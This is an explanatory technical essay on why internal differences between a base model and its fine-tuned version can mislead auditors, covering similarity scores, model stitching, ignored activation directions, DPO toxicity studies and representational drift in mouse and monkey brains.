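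### Stitching two networks together

Stitching measures whether one network can use another's activations. *Model Stitching*, a paper that extends the method to networks of different shapes, credits the idea to Lenc and Vedaldi in 2015. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak developed it in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021). The procedure is to take the first layers of network A and the last layers of network B, freeze both, and train only a simple map s between them. The result is

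stitching penalty = loss of (A's first layers → s → B's last layers) − loss of B

If the stitching penalty is zero or less, the two networks count as compatible at that layer. Models A and B from the small example, which CKA misjudges, correctly pass because a map that divides neuron 1 by 3 and multiplies neuron 2 by 3 turns A's activations into B's exactly.

Stitching can work in one direction and fail in the other. The model with the silenced neuron can use the full model's activations by dropping neuron 2, but no map can recover neuron 2 from the silenced model's activations. Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that two layers hold the same information about a task only if stitching works both ways, assuming that each network makes the best use of its own activations. They also prove that layers with the same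 information about the input support every task equally well, but that the converse fails. Two sentiment classifiers could be equally good even if one also encodes the text's length and the other its language. A similarity score would reflect this difference, although no output depends on it.

Stitching and CKA can also disagree after further training. *Causes of Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation* (2022) compared an image-labelling network before and after it learned new classes. In the later layers, CKA showed only a minor change for two of the training methods, while stitching showed severe damage.

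### Networks that stitch well but use different information

Stitching can also give false negatives, where it misses a real difference between networks. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained one network to recognise greyscale handwritten digits and another to recognise plain patches of colour. They fed colour patches to the colour network and trained a stitch from it into the digit network. The stitched network classified the colours with 100% accuracy at every layer they tried, while the digit network was 99% accurate on its own task. The two networks can't be relying on the same information, because the colour patches contain no digits.

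They also tried stitching without a first network, using random vectors grouped into one cluster per class. They stitched these into a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Accuracy was at least 96.6% from the third block of layers onwards, compared with the network's usual 76.1%, but stayed below 5% in the first two blocks.

Smith and colleagues think clustering explains most of this, and the algebra supports this explanation. A linear map can send ten linearly independent points to any ten targets. If a layer has hundreds of dimensions and its activations form ten tight clusters, a stitch can move each cluster to where the second network represents one of its own classes, regardless of what the clusters mean. A failed stitch is also ambiguous, because a good map may not exist or training may not have found it.

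Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, agree that these results are misleading but think stitching can be repaired. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until the first network's activations almost match those for the real image. The resulting synthetic image can differ from the real one in anything that barely affects those activations. They train the stitch on the synthetic images to reproduce the second network's response to them, then test it on real images. If the first network responds only to colour and the second relies on shape, the synthetic images will have the right colour but meaningless shapes, so the second network's response to them will be wrong and the stitch will learn the wrong map.

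This change makes networks that rely on different cues look less similar. The fix requires the second network's own responses as the training target. Smith and colleagues used the correct labels instead, so their calculation did not include the second network's responses to the synthetic images. The fix has only been shown for small image classifiers, and Athanasiadis and colleagues had to judge success by whether the results matched intuition, because nobody has an objective measure of how similar two networks should be.

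### Nearly identical outputs from very different activations

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, ask the question from the other end. If two models' outputs are close, must their activations be similar? They study models of the form

P(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y))

Here f(x) is the final activation vector for input x, and g(y) is a learned vector for output y. Most language models have this form, with one g(y) per token.

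If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, their final activations differ only by an invertible linear map, provided that the vectors f(x) and g(y), measured from a reference point, span the whole space (a diversity condition). CCA would then correctly give 1, though CKA could still be low.

The guarantee does not hold when the outputs are only nearly the same. Nielsen and colleagues prove that for any KL divergence above zero, however small, two models can be at least that close and still have final activations that no linear map relates. The theorem requires more possible outputs than dimensions in f(x), which is easily true of language models, and it assumes networks large enough to compute the f and g used in the proof.

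The proof relies on the fact that differences in the probabilities of unlikely outputs add little to the KL divergence. Suppose two models both give "cat" a probability of 0.9999. The first gives "dog" 0.00009 and "ship" 0.00001, and the second swaps these two values. The KL divergence is 0.00008 × ln 9 ≈ 0.00018. But log(P(dog)/P(ship)), which equals f(x) · (g(dog) − g(ship)), is about 2.2 in the first model and −2.2 in the second, so the first represents the cat as slightly dog-like and the second as slightly ship-like. When this happens for many inputs, the arrangement of clusters can differ. In a simulation, lengthening the vectors g(y) from 3 to 18 cut the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation never rose above 0.001.

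This proves that such pairs exist, but it doesn't show that training often produces them. The closest real example in the paper is two image classifiers with nearly equal losses (1.19 and 1.18). One placed trucks between cars and ships, the other between cars and horses, and their average canonical correlation was 0.55. But the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so their outputs were far apart. In experiments on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar activations.

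Nielsen and colleagues also construct a stricter distance between outputs, which compares log-probabilities so that differences in improbable outputs count too. If this distance is at most ε, then the dissimilarity of the final activations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. Since the largest meaningful dissimilarity is 1, the bound for a model with 4,096 dimensions is informative only if ε is below 1/8,192. Both results cover only the final layer, and extending them to earlier layers is an open problem.

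### What an auditor can infer from a low score

Suppose CKA between a base model and its fine-tuned version falls sharply at layer 20. The drop shows that the activations at that layer changed on those inputs in a way that a rotation can't explain, which is a good reason for an auditor to look there first. It isn't evidence that the behaviour changed, because a rescaling of some directions, a handful of extreme inputs, or the loss of a detail that no later layer uses could each produce the same score.

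Some causes of a low similarity score are easy to check. If CCA stays high while CKA falls, and there are plenty of inputs, the layer probably holds the same information in different proportions. Recomputing the score without the most extreme inputs shows whether a few of them caused the drop. The score also needs a baseline. Ding and colleagues used the distance between two models trained from different seeds. For a fine-tuned model, the natural equivalent would be several copies fine-tuned on harmless data.

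The auditor should then compare the two models' outputs on the same inputs. If the KL divergence is close to zero, the internal difference is probably inert or dormant, but similarity scores can't distinguish the two. A high score doesn't rule out a difference in behaviour either, since silencing a neuron that half the output depends on can leave CKA at 0.99995.

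## Activation changes that later layers ignore or undo

The effect of a change in one layer's activations on the output depends on what later layers do with it. They may not respond to its direction, or they may each shrink it a little until almost nothing is left. Other changes from the same fine-tuning can also cancel it. Even a large change can disappear in these ways, and a tiny one can reverse the model's answer.

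### Directions that have no effect

Let h be the activation at some layer and y the model's output. A small change Δh in the activation changes the output by approximately

Δy ≈ J Δh

J is the Jacobian of the later layers, a matrix whose entries are the rates at which each output changes with each coordinate of the activation h. The vectors that J maps to zero form its null space. Any activation change Δh is the sum of a part in the null space and a part perpendicular to it, and to first order only the perpendicular part affects the output.

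Suppose h has two coordinates, the later layers compute the score 4h₁ − 3h₂, and the model answers "yes" if the score is positive. Then J is (4, −3). Its null space is the line through the origin and (3, 4), because 4 × 3 − 3 × 4 = 0.

| Change to h | Size of change | New h | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | (1, 1.3) | 0.1 | yes |
| (1.8, 2.4) | 3 | (2.8, 3.7) | 0.1 | yes |
| (−0.08, 0.06) | 0.1 | (0.92, 1.36) | −0.4 | no |

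A diffing tool that ranked changes by size would put the harmless one first, at 30 times the size of the one that matters. (Neuroscientists use the same idea to explain how motor cortex can be active without moving a muscle.)

Exact null spaces are rarer in language models. Qwen2-0.5B has 896 coordinates in its residual stream and 151,936 possible tokens, so few directions will leave every token's score unchanged. Many directions may still have very little effect, and these correspond to the small singular values of J.

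Training tends to produce activation directions that later layers ignore. When gradient descent updates a weight matrix, each example changes the matrix only along that example's input activation vector, so weights that read from directions the activations never use keep their random starting values. *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (2026) confirmed that, as a small image classifier trained, its Jacobian lined up with the directions along which the activations varied most.

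Weight decay shrinks weights that a network doesn't use during training. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* that a network trained with weight decay will ignore variation in a direction it never encountered in training. If fine-tuning moves activations in a direction the base model never used, the base model's later layers will probably respond weakly. But the fine-tuned model's later layers may have learned to use that direction, so the Jacobian used to test whether they ignore the change has to be computed on the fine-tuned model.

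### Scale and constants

Normalisation removes the scale of a vector. RMSNorm gives the same result for (3, 4) and (6, 8), so doubling the residual stream just before the final normalisation doesn't change any output. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) also proves that in a fully normalised network, the derivative of the output is zero when the weights change only in scale.

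Doubling the stream at an earlier layer can change the output, because each layer normalises only the copy it reads and adds its result to the original. Suppose the stream is (3, 4) and the next layer adds (1, −1), giving (4, 3). If we double the stream first, that layer still adds (1, −1), but the sum is (7, 7), which points in a different direction. Later layers' additions change the direction of a longer stream less. A change of scale is therefore certain to be harmless only after the last layer has added its result.

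The softmax function, which turns a model's raw token scores (logits) into probabilities, ignores a constant added to every logit:

e^(zᵢ + c) / Σ e^(zⱼ + c) = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and so do logits of 102, 101 and 100. A diff of the raw logits would show a change of 100 for every token, so an analyst should compare the probabilities instead.

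Attention also uses softmax, to convert attention scores into weights. In a head without rotary encoding, adding the same vector b to every key changes all of a query q's scores by the same amount, q · b. Softmax cancels this shift, so the attention weights stay the same.

### Later layers that change to match

Fine-tuning usually adjusts many layers at once. Let g be the base model's later layers and g′ the fine-tuned model's. The total change in output has two parts:

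Δy = [g(h + Δh) − g(h)] + [g′(h + Δh) − g(h + Δh)]

The first bracket is the effect of the new activation on the old layers, and the second is the effect of changing those layers. These effects can cancel. In the two-coordinate example, the change of size 0.1 lowered the score by 0.5. If fine-tuning also adds 0.5 to the score in a later layer, the score returns to 0.1 and the answer is "yes" again.

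Standard training scores only the output, so it doesn't penalise an internal change that a later layer cancels. Such a change can mislead a patching test. If the base model lacks the cancelling step, copying the fine-tuned activation into it can change its answer, which makes the difference seem to matter even though the two models agree on that input.

Unlike a symmetry, this kind of compensation may not hold for every input. The added 0.5 is a constant, so it cancels the activation change only where that change lowers the score by 0.5. If a rare trigger doubles the activation change, the score becomes 0.1 − 1.0 + 0.5 = −0.4, and the fine-tuned model answers "no". Compensation also differs from the repair that can follow an ablation, which happens within a single run, without further training.

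### Plateaus around ordinary activations

Later layers can also remove a change without retraining. Suppose an activation z is normally 0 or 1, and each later layer replaces it with 3z² − 2z³, which moves values towards the nearer of the two.

| Starting value | After one layer | After three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.00002 |
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.972 | 0.99998 |

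Moving z from 0 to 0.1 has almost no effect after three layers, but moving it from 0.4 to 0.6 changes the result by 0.61.

Real language models show a similar pattern. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, studied Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took pairs of prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence with "in" as its last word. For each prompt they recorded the residual stream at the last token after the first layer, which gave vectors A and B. They then ran the first prompt again with A replaced by

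A + α(B − A)

for 50 evenly spaced values of α from 0 to 1. At each step they measured how far the residual stream after the last layer had moved from its original value.

For prompts with different meanings, the distance stayed nearly flat, jumped, and flattened out again. It would have risen in a straight line if the model responded in proportion to the change. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions. They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. The jump was sharper in larger models and after more training, while untrained models gave almost straight lines.

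Pairs with similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", also gave nearly straight lines in Qwen2-0.5B. Janiak and colleagues think both prompts in such a pair lie in the same region. They divided each curve by its own final distance, so a straight line can represent a very small total change. Starting from a later layer made the jump smoother but didn't remove it. They report similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

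Gates, the units that let a signal through or block it, are a poor guide to these boundaries. In Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of gates changed sign between the two ends of a path that seemed to cross only one boundary. But Janiak and colleagues compared the gates only at the two ends, so the count doesn't show how many changed sign while the output barely changed.

The size of a plateau also depends on direction. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) rotates an activation towards a chosen direction while keeping its length fixed, so a change in length cannot explain the result. It changes the residual stream at an early layer and measures the response at the second-to-last layer, because earlier work found clearer plateaus with more layers in between. The toy example behaves the same way.

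*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) adds a vector of increasing length at layer 6 and measures the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions, using about 2 million tokens of text. Two real activations at that layer are about 82 units apart on average. By that standard, a difference of 5 between two models' activations would be small, although its effect would still depend on its direction.

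Random noise is a misleading baseline for judging whether later layers will ignore an activation change. According to *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), GPT-2 is more sensitive to a move towards another real activation than to a move in a random direction. Fine-tuning changes aren't random, so they may affect a model's output even when noise of the same size doesn't.

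In the same paper, artificial activations built from dictionary latents lacked the plateaus that surround real activations. So when a test writes a dictionary's reconstruction back into a model, a small error that would have little effect on the output near a real activation might change it near the reconstructed one.

### Directions and components that move during training

In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) followed features through the training of Pythia and GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, which are dictionaries trained on a single model. At each saved checkpoint, they trained the previous checkpoint's dictionary further on the new activations so they could follow the same latent over time.

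In one study, a feature counted as formed once its meaning had settled and stayed the same until the end of training. For example, a latent might fire on the word "century" from the first checkpoint to the last. The directions of formed features kept changing until late in training. An analyst who compared two checkpoints by the angle between matching latents could therefore report a change in a feature that still responds to the same text.

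This is only moderate evidence that such drift is harmless. Xu and colleagues judged meaning by reading the passages that activated each latent most strongly, and did not test whether the drift affected the model's outputs. Retraining the dictionary could also account for some of the movement. They checked that the eventual convergence was not an artifact of their method, but this doesn't rule out artifacts before that point.

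Whole components can change roles too. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked Pythia models over 300 billion tokens of training. In one task, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Some attention heads detect the repeated name, others use this to steer attention away from it, and name-mover heads copy the remaining name to the output.

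In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 of layer 4 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Towards the end of training, the main head for continuing sequences (such as predicting "Friday" after "Thursday") lost that function, and a head in another layer took it over. Performance on the tasks stayed roughly stable throughout.

To test whether the algorithm had survived, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the performance depended on each of its steps. They disrupted the heads responsible for a step, then divided the effect by that of disrupting every component that could have contributed to the step. The ratio was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the output. It didn't shift dramatically when individual heads changed roles.

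A head-by-head diff of two such checkpoints would correctly show that a name-mover head had disappeared, but the model would not have lost the ability. This evidence comes from simple tasks and one family of models. The swaps also happened during pretraining, and a short round of fine-tuning may cause fewer. A head that has been replaced on this task could still matter on other kinds of text, where Tigges and colleagues note that the behaviour of name-mover heads is still uncharacterised.

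### Small weight changes that alter behaviour

Small internal differences can also be misleading, because they can accompany large changes in behaviour. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train GPT2-medium to avoid toxic language. DPO takes pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet every parameter vector they compared had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before training.

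Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.99 are still 0.14 apart. But small changes can have a large effect mainly because there are so many of them. GPT2-medium has 24 layers with 4,096 neurons each in its feed-forward blocks, or 98,304 in total. If every neuron's contribution shifts by 0.0001 in the same direction, the total shift is 9.8. If the signs are random, the typical total is only about 0.03, even though the individual shifts are the same size.

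Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. Lee and colleagues found that the vectors promoting toxic words barely changed during fine-tuning. Instead, the residual stream shifted, so the neurons that add those vectors fired less strongly. The model could still produce toxic text. When they multiplied the input weights of just seven of these neurons by ten, the toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its value before fine-tuning.

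Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, showed that lower activation of toxic neurons explains only part of DPO's effect on toxicity. In four models, including GPT2-medium, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average post-DPO activations and left everything else unchanged. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the reduction in toxicity.

The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons. Slightly more than half of them moved the residual stream away from the toxic direction and the others moved it towards it, so much of the change cancelled out. When Yang and colleagues patched only neurons that reduced toxicity, the effect was larger than DPO's in two models and slightly smaller in the other two. The selection left out the neurons that worked against the reduction, so this result doesn't show that patching works better than DPO in general.

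An auditor who ranked weights by how far they had moved could easily have missed this change, and one who looked only at neurons obviously connected to swearing would have missed most of it.

### When an ignored direction starts to matter

The Jacobian describes only small changes around one activation. Suppose the later layers in the two-coordinate example also subtract ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 10). At the original activation, (1, 1.3), h₁ + h₂ is far below 10, so the added ReLU outputs 0. It still outputs 0 after the change of size 3, so the score stays at 0.1.

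On another input the activation might be (5, 6), which gives a score of 20 − 18 − 1 = 1 and the answer "yes". Adding the same change, (1.8, 2.4), gives (6.8, 8.4) and a score of 2 − 5.2 = −3.2, so the answer becomes "no". The direction was in the null space for the first input but not for the second.

The test can also fail on a single input if the change is large enough. Doubling the change at the original activation gives (4.6, 6.1), which switches the extra unit on and lowers the score to −0.6. The exact formula uses the Jacobian averaged over the whole path from the old activation to the new one:

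Δy = [∫₀¹ J(h + tΔh) dt] Δh

The output can change even if the Jacobian J gives J Δh = 0 at the start of the path between the two activations, because J Δh can become nonzero further along. In practice it's simpler to run the later layers on both activations and compare the outputs, then use the Jacobian to explain the result.

Bushnaq and colleagues look for directions that have no effect on a whole dataset by averaging JᵀJ over its inputs, where J is the Jacobian. If the average matrix sends a direction to zero, J also sends it to zero on every input. They warn that higher-order terms can still change the output. They also raise the concern that weights with no effect on the training data may matter on other data, though they expect weight decay to reduce this problem.

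*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) measured how a randomly initialised network's predictions responded to small changes in its weights, and the result depended heavily on the choice of inputs. On a test set of handwritten digits, about 600 independent directions in weight space had almost no effect on the predictions. On images of white noise, there was no such group of directions. The experiment concerns weights rather than activations, and few auditors care about white noise, but a test on the digits alone would have made all 600 directions look inert.

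## Changing neural codes behind stable behaviour in animals

The neurons that respond to a place, a smell or a step in a task can change over days or weeks while the animal behaves as before, which neuroscientists call representational drift. This is good evidence that an internal code can change without a change in behaviour, but some of the apparent drift comes from the recording method or from small changes in what the animal does.

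### Recordings from three brain areas

The experiment that made drift widely known appeared in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2013. In Live Science's *Memories aren't static in the brain*, the neuroscientist Daniel Dombeck says it "blew everyone's mind". The researchers studied place cells in the mouse hippocampus, each of which fires when the animal is in one part of its surroundings, called the cell's place field. They made neurons glow when active and fixed a microscope weighing under two grams to each mouse's head. They followed 515 to 1,040 neurons in each of four mice as the animals ran back and forth on a familiar 84-centimetre track in ten sessions over 45 days.

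Sessions five days apart shared about 25% of their place cells, and sessions 30 days apart only about 15%. But a cell with a place field in both sessions usually had it in the same spot. Because of this, even a decoder trained on data from 30 days earlier could estimate the mouse's position from its neural activity, with a median error of no more than about 13 centimetres.

Running along a track may not require these cells. In *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017) used a task that does depend on the region they recorded. Five mice ran through a virtual T-shaped maze in which white or black walls indicated whether to turn left or right at the end. The mice were already experts, and their performance stayed mostly stable during the month of recording.

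On a given day, about 29% of the active neurons predicted the trial type (white and left, or black and right) better than chance. Only about 2% of these did so on every day that the researchers could identify them. In a separate group of mice, Driscoll and colleagues silenced the region with light, and accuracy fell from about 85% to just above chance. The silencing may also have affected neighbouring areas, but the drop is still fairly strong evidence that the mice were using a region whose code was changing.

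The largest change was in the piriform cortex, which processes smells. In *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020) used fixed electrodes to follow 379 neurons in six mice for 32 days. They presented the same odours every eight days and compared the size of each neuron's responses using R², where 1 would mean that one day's responses predicted another's perfectly.

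| Time between recordings | R² |
|---|---|
| Same day | 0.94 |
| 8 days | 0.52 |
| 16 days | 0.31 |
| 24 days | 0.22 |
| 32 days | 0.08 |

A classifier trained to identify odours from neural activity on day 0 performed close to chance by day 32, although a new classifier trained on activity from day 32 worked almost as well as the original had on day 0.

Schoonover and colleagues also paired one odour with a mild shock to see whether drift would affect behaviour. The mice kept trying to escape from that odour throughout the experiment, while its neural code drifted at about 1.2 degrees a day, roughly as fast as the code for neutral odours. (The angle is between the lists of neural responses on different days, and 90 degrees means that they are uncorrelated.)

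This result is harder to interpret than the maze result because Schoonover and colleagues did not test whether the mice needed piriform cortex to recognise the odour. They acknowledge that piriform cortex may play no part in identifying odours. The olfactory bulb sends signals directly to several other regions as well as to piriform cortex, and *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* found that neurons in the bulb respond to odours fairly consistently over months. If the escape response uses a route that bypasses piriform cortex, the drift there does not affect that behaviour.

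### Drift that comes from the electrodes

Some apparent drift is spurious because the researchers are no longer recording the same neurons. Schoonover and colleagues checked for this by comparing the shape of each neuron's electrical signal over time. The median correlation between a neuron's signals on day 0 and day 32 was 0.97, compared with 0.31 between different neurons on the same day. Responses to unfamiliar odours also drifted more than twice as fast as responses to familiar ones in the same neurons during the same sessions. Losing track of neurons would have affected both sets of responses equally.

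Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior*, recorded from six monkeys that moved a handle from a central point to one of several targets. Some recordings spanned two years. In motor areas, the electrodes stayed in place but gradually picked up different neurons, and the signals on individual electrodes changed greatly.

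Gallego and colleagues thought the shared patterns of activity might stay stable even if the recorded neurons changed. For each day, they reduced the activity on roughly a hundred channels to its main shared patterns, using ten for primary motor cortex. They then used canonical correlation analysis, the method behind the CCA score, to find the linear maps that made two days' patterns match best. In one monkey, this alignment raised the similarity between days from 0.38 to 0.93, where 1 means as similar as two sets of trials from the same day.

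The aligned patterns also predicted behaviour. In an example from one monkey, a classifier using activity from an area that plans movements predicted the upcoming target correctly 73% of the time when trained and tested on the same day. When tested on a different day, it was correct 54% of the time with alignment and 23% without. There were eight targets, so guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time.

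CCA ignores any invertible linear map, so it might make unstable activity look stable. To test this, Gallego and colleagues distorted the recorded patterns nonlinearly while keeping many of their statistical properties, and alignment then worked significantly less well. They acknowledge that CCA still cannot distinguish a real linear change in the brain's activity from a change in which neurons the electrodes sampled.

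In *Long-term stability of single neuron activity in the motor system*, Jensen, Kadmon Harpaz and colleagues (2022) recorded continuously from the same neurons in rats for several weeks while the animals performed learned and innate movements. Individual neurons in motor cortex and the striatum, a deeper area involved in movement, kept stable activity patterns. Their activity drifted slightly, but small changes in the rats' behaviour could explain this, so motor areas may have little drift when behaviour stays the same.

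It's unclear how far alignment can explain drift elsewhere. Faillace, Go and colleagues (2025) argue in a conference poster, *Single neuron representational drift in CA1*, that it can explain drift in the hippocampus. It seems less promising for piriform cortex, where Schoonover and colleagues measured how similar the responses to different odours were to one another. Rotating the whole code would leave these similarities unchanged, but they also drifted, and eventually matched the original ones little better than if the odour labels had been shuffled.

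### Changes in behaviour that nobody noticed

A mouse can perform a task equally well on two days but be sleepier or run differently on one of them. Sadeh and Clopath (2022), in *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift*, asked how much this kind of variation contributes to drift in sensory areas. In a large public set of recordings from the Allen Brain Observatory, they found that changes in neural responses matched changes in the animals' behavioural state, such as their level of arousal. The journal *eLife*, in its evaluation of the paper, judged that the data supported the main conclusions and raised important questions about earlier accounts of drift in these areas.

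*Representational drift in the mouse visual cortex* (Deitch, Rubin and Ziv, 2021) reports drift in that region, but other recordings show that it depends on what the mouse sees. Responses to moving stripes stayed stable for weeks while responses to natural films changed considerably, so a researcher who tested only stripes would miss the drift.

Driscoll and colleagues had already tried to rule out changes in behaviour as the cause. For each neuron, they fitted a model that predicted its activity from the mouse's running, its position in the maze, the trial type and the rewards. If the neuron's role was fixed and only the behaviour varied, a model fitted on one day should also work on later days. For most neurons it stopped working within weeks, and only about 7% kept a consistent relationship to behaviour over a 20-day interval. But the models only accounted for behaviour the researchers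 measured, so a change in arousal, for example, could still have contributed to the change in activity.

Schoonover and colleagues make a different argument, based on timing. An animal's arousal rises and falls, so responses that depended on it should sometimes return to their earlier values. But in piriform cortex the changes accumulated, with each recording less like the first than the previous one had been. This is a good argument against fluctuations around a fixed average, but it wouldn't rule out a slow trend, such as a mouse gradually becoming bored with the odours.

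Critics of the 2013 hippocampus experiment wondered whether smells or sounds had changed between sessions. *Hippocampal representations drift in stable multisensory environments* (2025), from Dombeck's laboratory, addressed this concern directly by using virtual reality to control the input to several of the mice's senses. According to IFLScience's *Memories of places drift in the brain*, the researchers identified 391 place cells in six mice on the first day, and only 164 (42%) had the same place fields on day 5. Dombeck had expected the hippocampal memories to be more stable.

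Differences in sensory input or behaviour had no detectable effect on the rate of drift. The best predictor was each neuron's excitability, with more excitable neurons drifting less. This makes it hard to attribute hippocampal drift mainly to changing surroundings or behaviour. The result doesn't contradict Sadeh and Clopath, because sensory areas may well depend more on the animal's state. This recording also lasted only five days, while the others covered weeks.

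### How behaviour could survive drift

Whether drift affects behaviour depends on how downstream circuits use a region's activity. The simplest explanation for stable behaviour is that most drift occurs in directions that don't affect those circuits, like the null-space directions in a neural network. Driscoll and colleagues found some support for this in the maze data. Neurons often gained or lost a preference for one trial type, but only about 5% reversed it.

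Suppose a fixed readout sums the signals of 100 neurons that each contribute +1 towards the correct turn. If 50 lose their preference and 5 reverse it, the total is 45 − 5 = 40, so the mouse still turns correctly. Neurons that gain a preference have no effect because the readout gives them no weight. Redundancy helps because a population with many more contributing neurons than it needs can lose some and still produce the correct turn.

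Drift doesn't need to be organised to avoid the directions that matter. As Driscoll and colleagues point out, most directions in a high-dimensional space are orthogonal to any particular one. Suppose the activity of 100 neurons moves by one unit in a random direction at each step, and a fixed reader responds to only one direction. The typical distances are:

| Steps | Total distance moved | Change along the reader's direction |
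|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 400 | 20 | 2 |

At every stage, only a tenth of the change affects the readout. But that tenth grows as the total change grows, so purely random drift would eventually disrupt the code. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* (2020) makes the same point, and says it is still unclear how far real drift is confined to directions that don't matter. In the maze experiment, a fixed decoder stayed above chance but became less accurate over time.

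Whatever reads the neural code may use only the stable cells, but this explanation fits the parietal data less well than the hippocampal data. *The representation of context in mouse hippocampus is preserved despite neural drift* notes that a minority of hippocampal cells can keep their spatial tuning for months. In the parietal data, the least consistent neurons carried more information about the trial type than the most consistent ones for most of the maze. The most consistent neurons were useful mainly near the final turn. The mice also seem to have needed the parietal region most when its stable cells were least informative. Silencing it during the first half of a trial badly impaired them, but silencing it during the second half had no significant effect.

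Another possibility is that the reader keeps adjusting. In the example above, a reader that recalibrated every 25 steps would typically have to correct for a change of about 0.5, however long the drift continued. Recalibrating requires some indication of the right answer, which practice could provide. Driscoll and colleagues suggest that an association the animal doesn't practise could be lost if the reader isn't updated for long enough. Schoonover and colleagues suggest that the brain might instead replay old activity while the animal rests, or that a more stable region could combine signals from the piriform cortex and the olfactory bulb.

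Micou and O'Leary (2023), in *Representational drift as a window into neural and behavioural plasticity*, attribute drift in the neural code partly to continual learning. If many settings of the connections between neurons produce equally good behaviour, small random changes during learning could move the brain from one setting to another without visibly affecting performance.

The evidence on how learning affects drift is mixed. Daily exposure to an odour slowed its drift in piriform cortex to 0.4 degrees a day, compared with 0.9 for unfamiliar odours, and the difference disappeared once the daily exposure stopped. Schoonover and colleagues think that experience with other odours overwrites a code that isn't regularly refreshed. If so, learning something new should speed up drift in existing codes. But when Driscoll and colleagues taught their mice new cues, day-to-day drift did not change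 noticeably. Elyasaf, Rubin and Ziv report in *Novel off-context experience constrains hippocampal representational drift* that new experiences elsewhere reduce drift in the hippocampus. Learning probably affects the rate of drift, but not simply by overwriting existing codes.

Drift might also be useful. *Hippocampal ensemble dynamics timestamp events in long-term memory* followed more than 1,000 hippocampal neurons per mouse for two weeks and proposes that the gradual change records when something happened. Two visits to the same place would then have different codes, which could help an animal tell the memories apart. The change would not affect a test of where the mouse is but might affect a test of when it last visited, so in the terms used for models, the difference would be dormant rather than inert.

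### What carries over to fine-tuned models

Several of these researchers have themselves drawn comparisons with artificial networks. Micou and O'Leary point to network models that continue to learn and explicitly predict drift. Gallego and colleagues discuss work by Sussillo and colleagues, who trained recurrent networks (networks that feed their activity back into themselves) to reproduce the muscle activity of a reaching monkey. The networks did so accurately, but their internal activity resembled the monkey's only when the researchers constrained the network during training. Jason Climer, a lead author on the virtual reality experiment, says more generally in Touchstone (2025), a university news release, that the brain's handling of memory could help improve AI.

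Sussillo's result is the closest to model diffing, because it shows the same behaviour arising from different internal activity in a system that researchers can inspect completely. The animal recordings show that this can also happen within one individual while it continues to use the changing region. An auditor who finds a changed code therefore shouldn't assume that the behaviour has changed, but the recordings provide very little evidence about how often fine-tuning produces harmless changes.

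One reason is that drift and fine-tuning have different causes. Drift continues after an animal has mastered a task, with no obvious target. Fine-tuning is meant to change a model's outputs, so a difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version is more likely to matter than a difference in an expert mouse's neural activity between two days. A better comparison for drift would be two checkpoints from late in training with the same performance, as in the Pythia models whose attention heads swapped roles.

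A brain can also keep adjusting how it reads its neural code as that code changes, but an ordinary deployed language model has fixed weights, so any compensation in its later layers must be in place by the end of training.

The animal experiments also have a much looser standard for "stable behaviour". A mouse in the maze makes one choice between left and right. The monkeys reached for the same targets for up to two years, but the average correlation between their hand velocities on different days could be as low as about 0.77. In a language model, the KL divergence would clearly show a shift that would be undetectable in a mouse's left or right turns.

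The biggest difference is that an auditor can run experiments that a neuroscientist can't. By day 32, a mouse's day-0 brain no longer exists, so nobody can test it on the day-32 odours or put its old activity into the new brain. Neuroscientists have to infer which changes in a region's activity don't affect the areas that receive its signals, using a sample of neurons recorded while the animal's mood and movements vary. An auditor can keep both models, give them exactly the same input and record every activation without losing track of any neuron. Most of the disputes about drift come from limits that an auditor doesn't have, so an auditor who suspects that a difference is harmless can test it directly instead of relying on the analogy.

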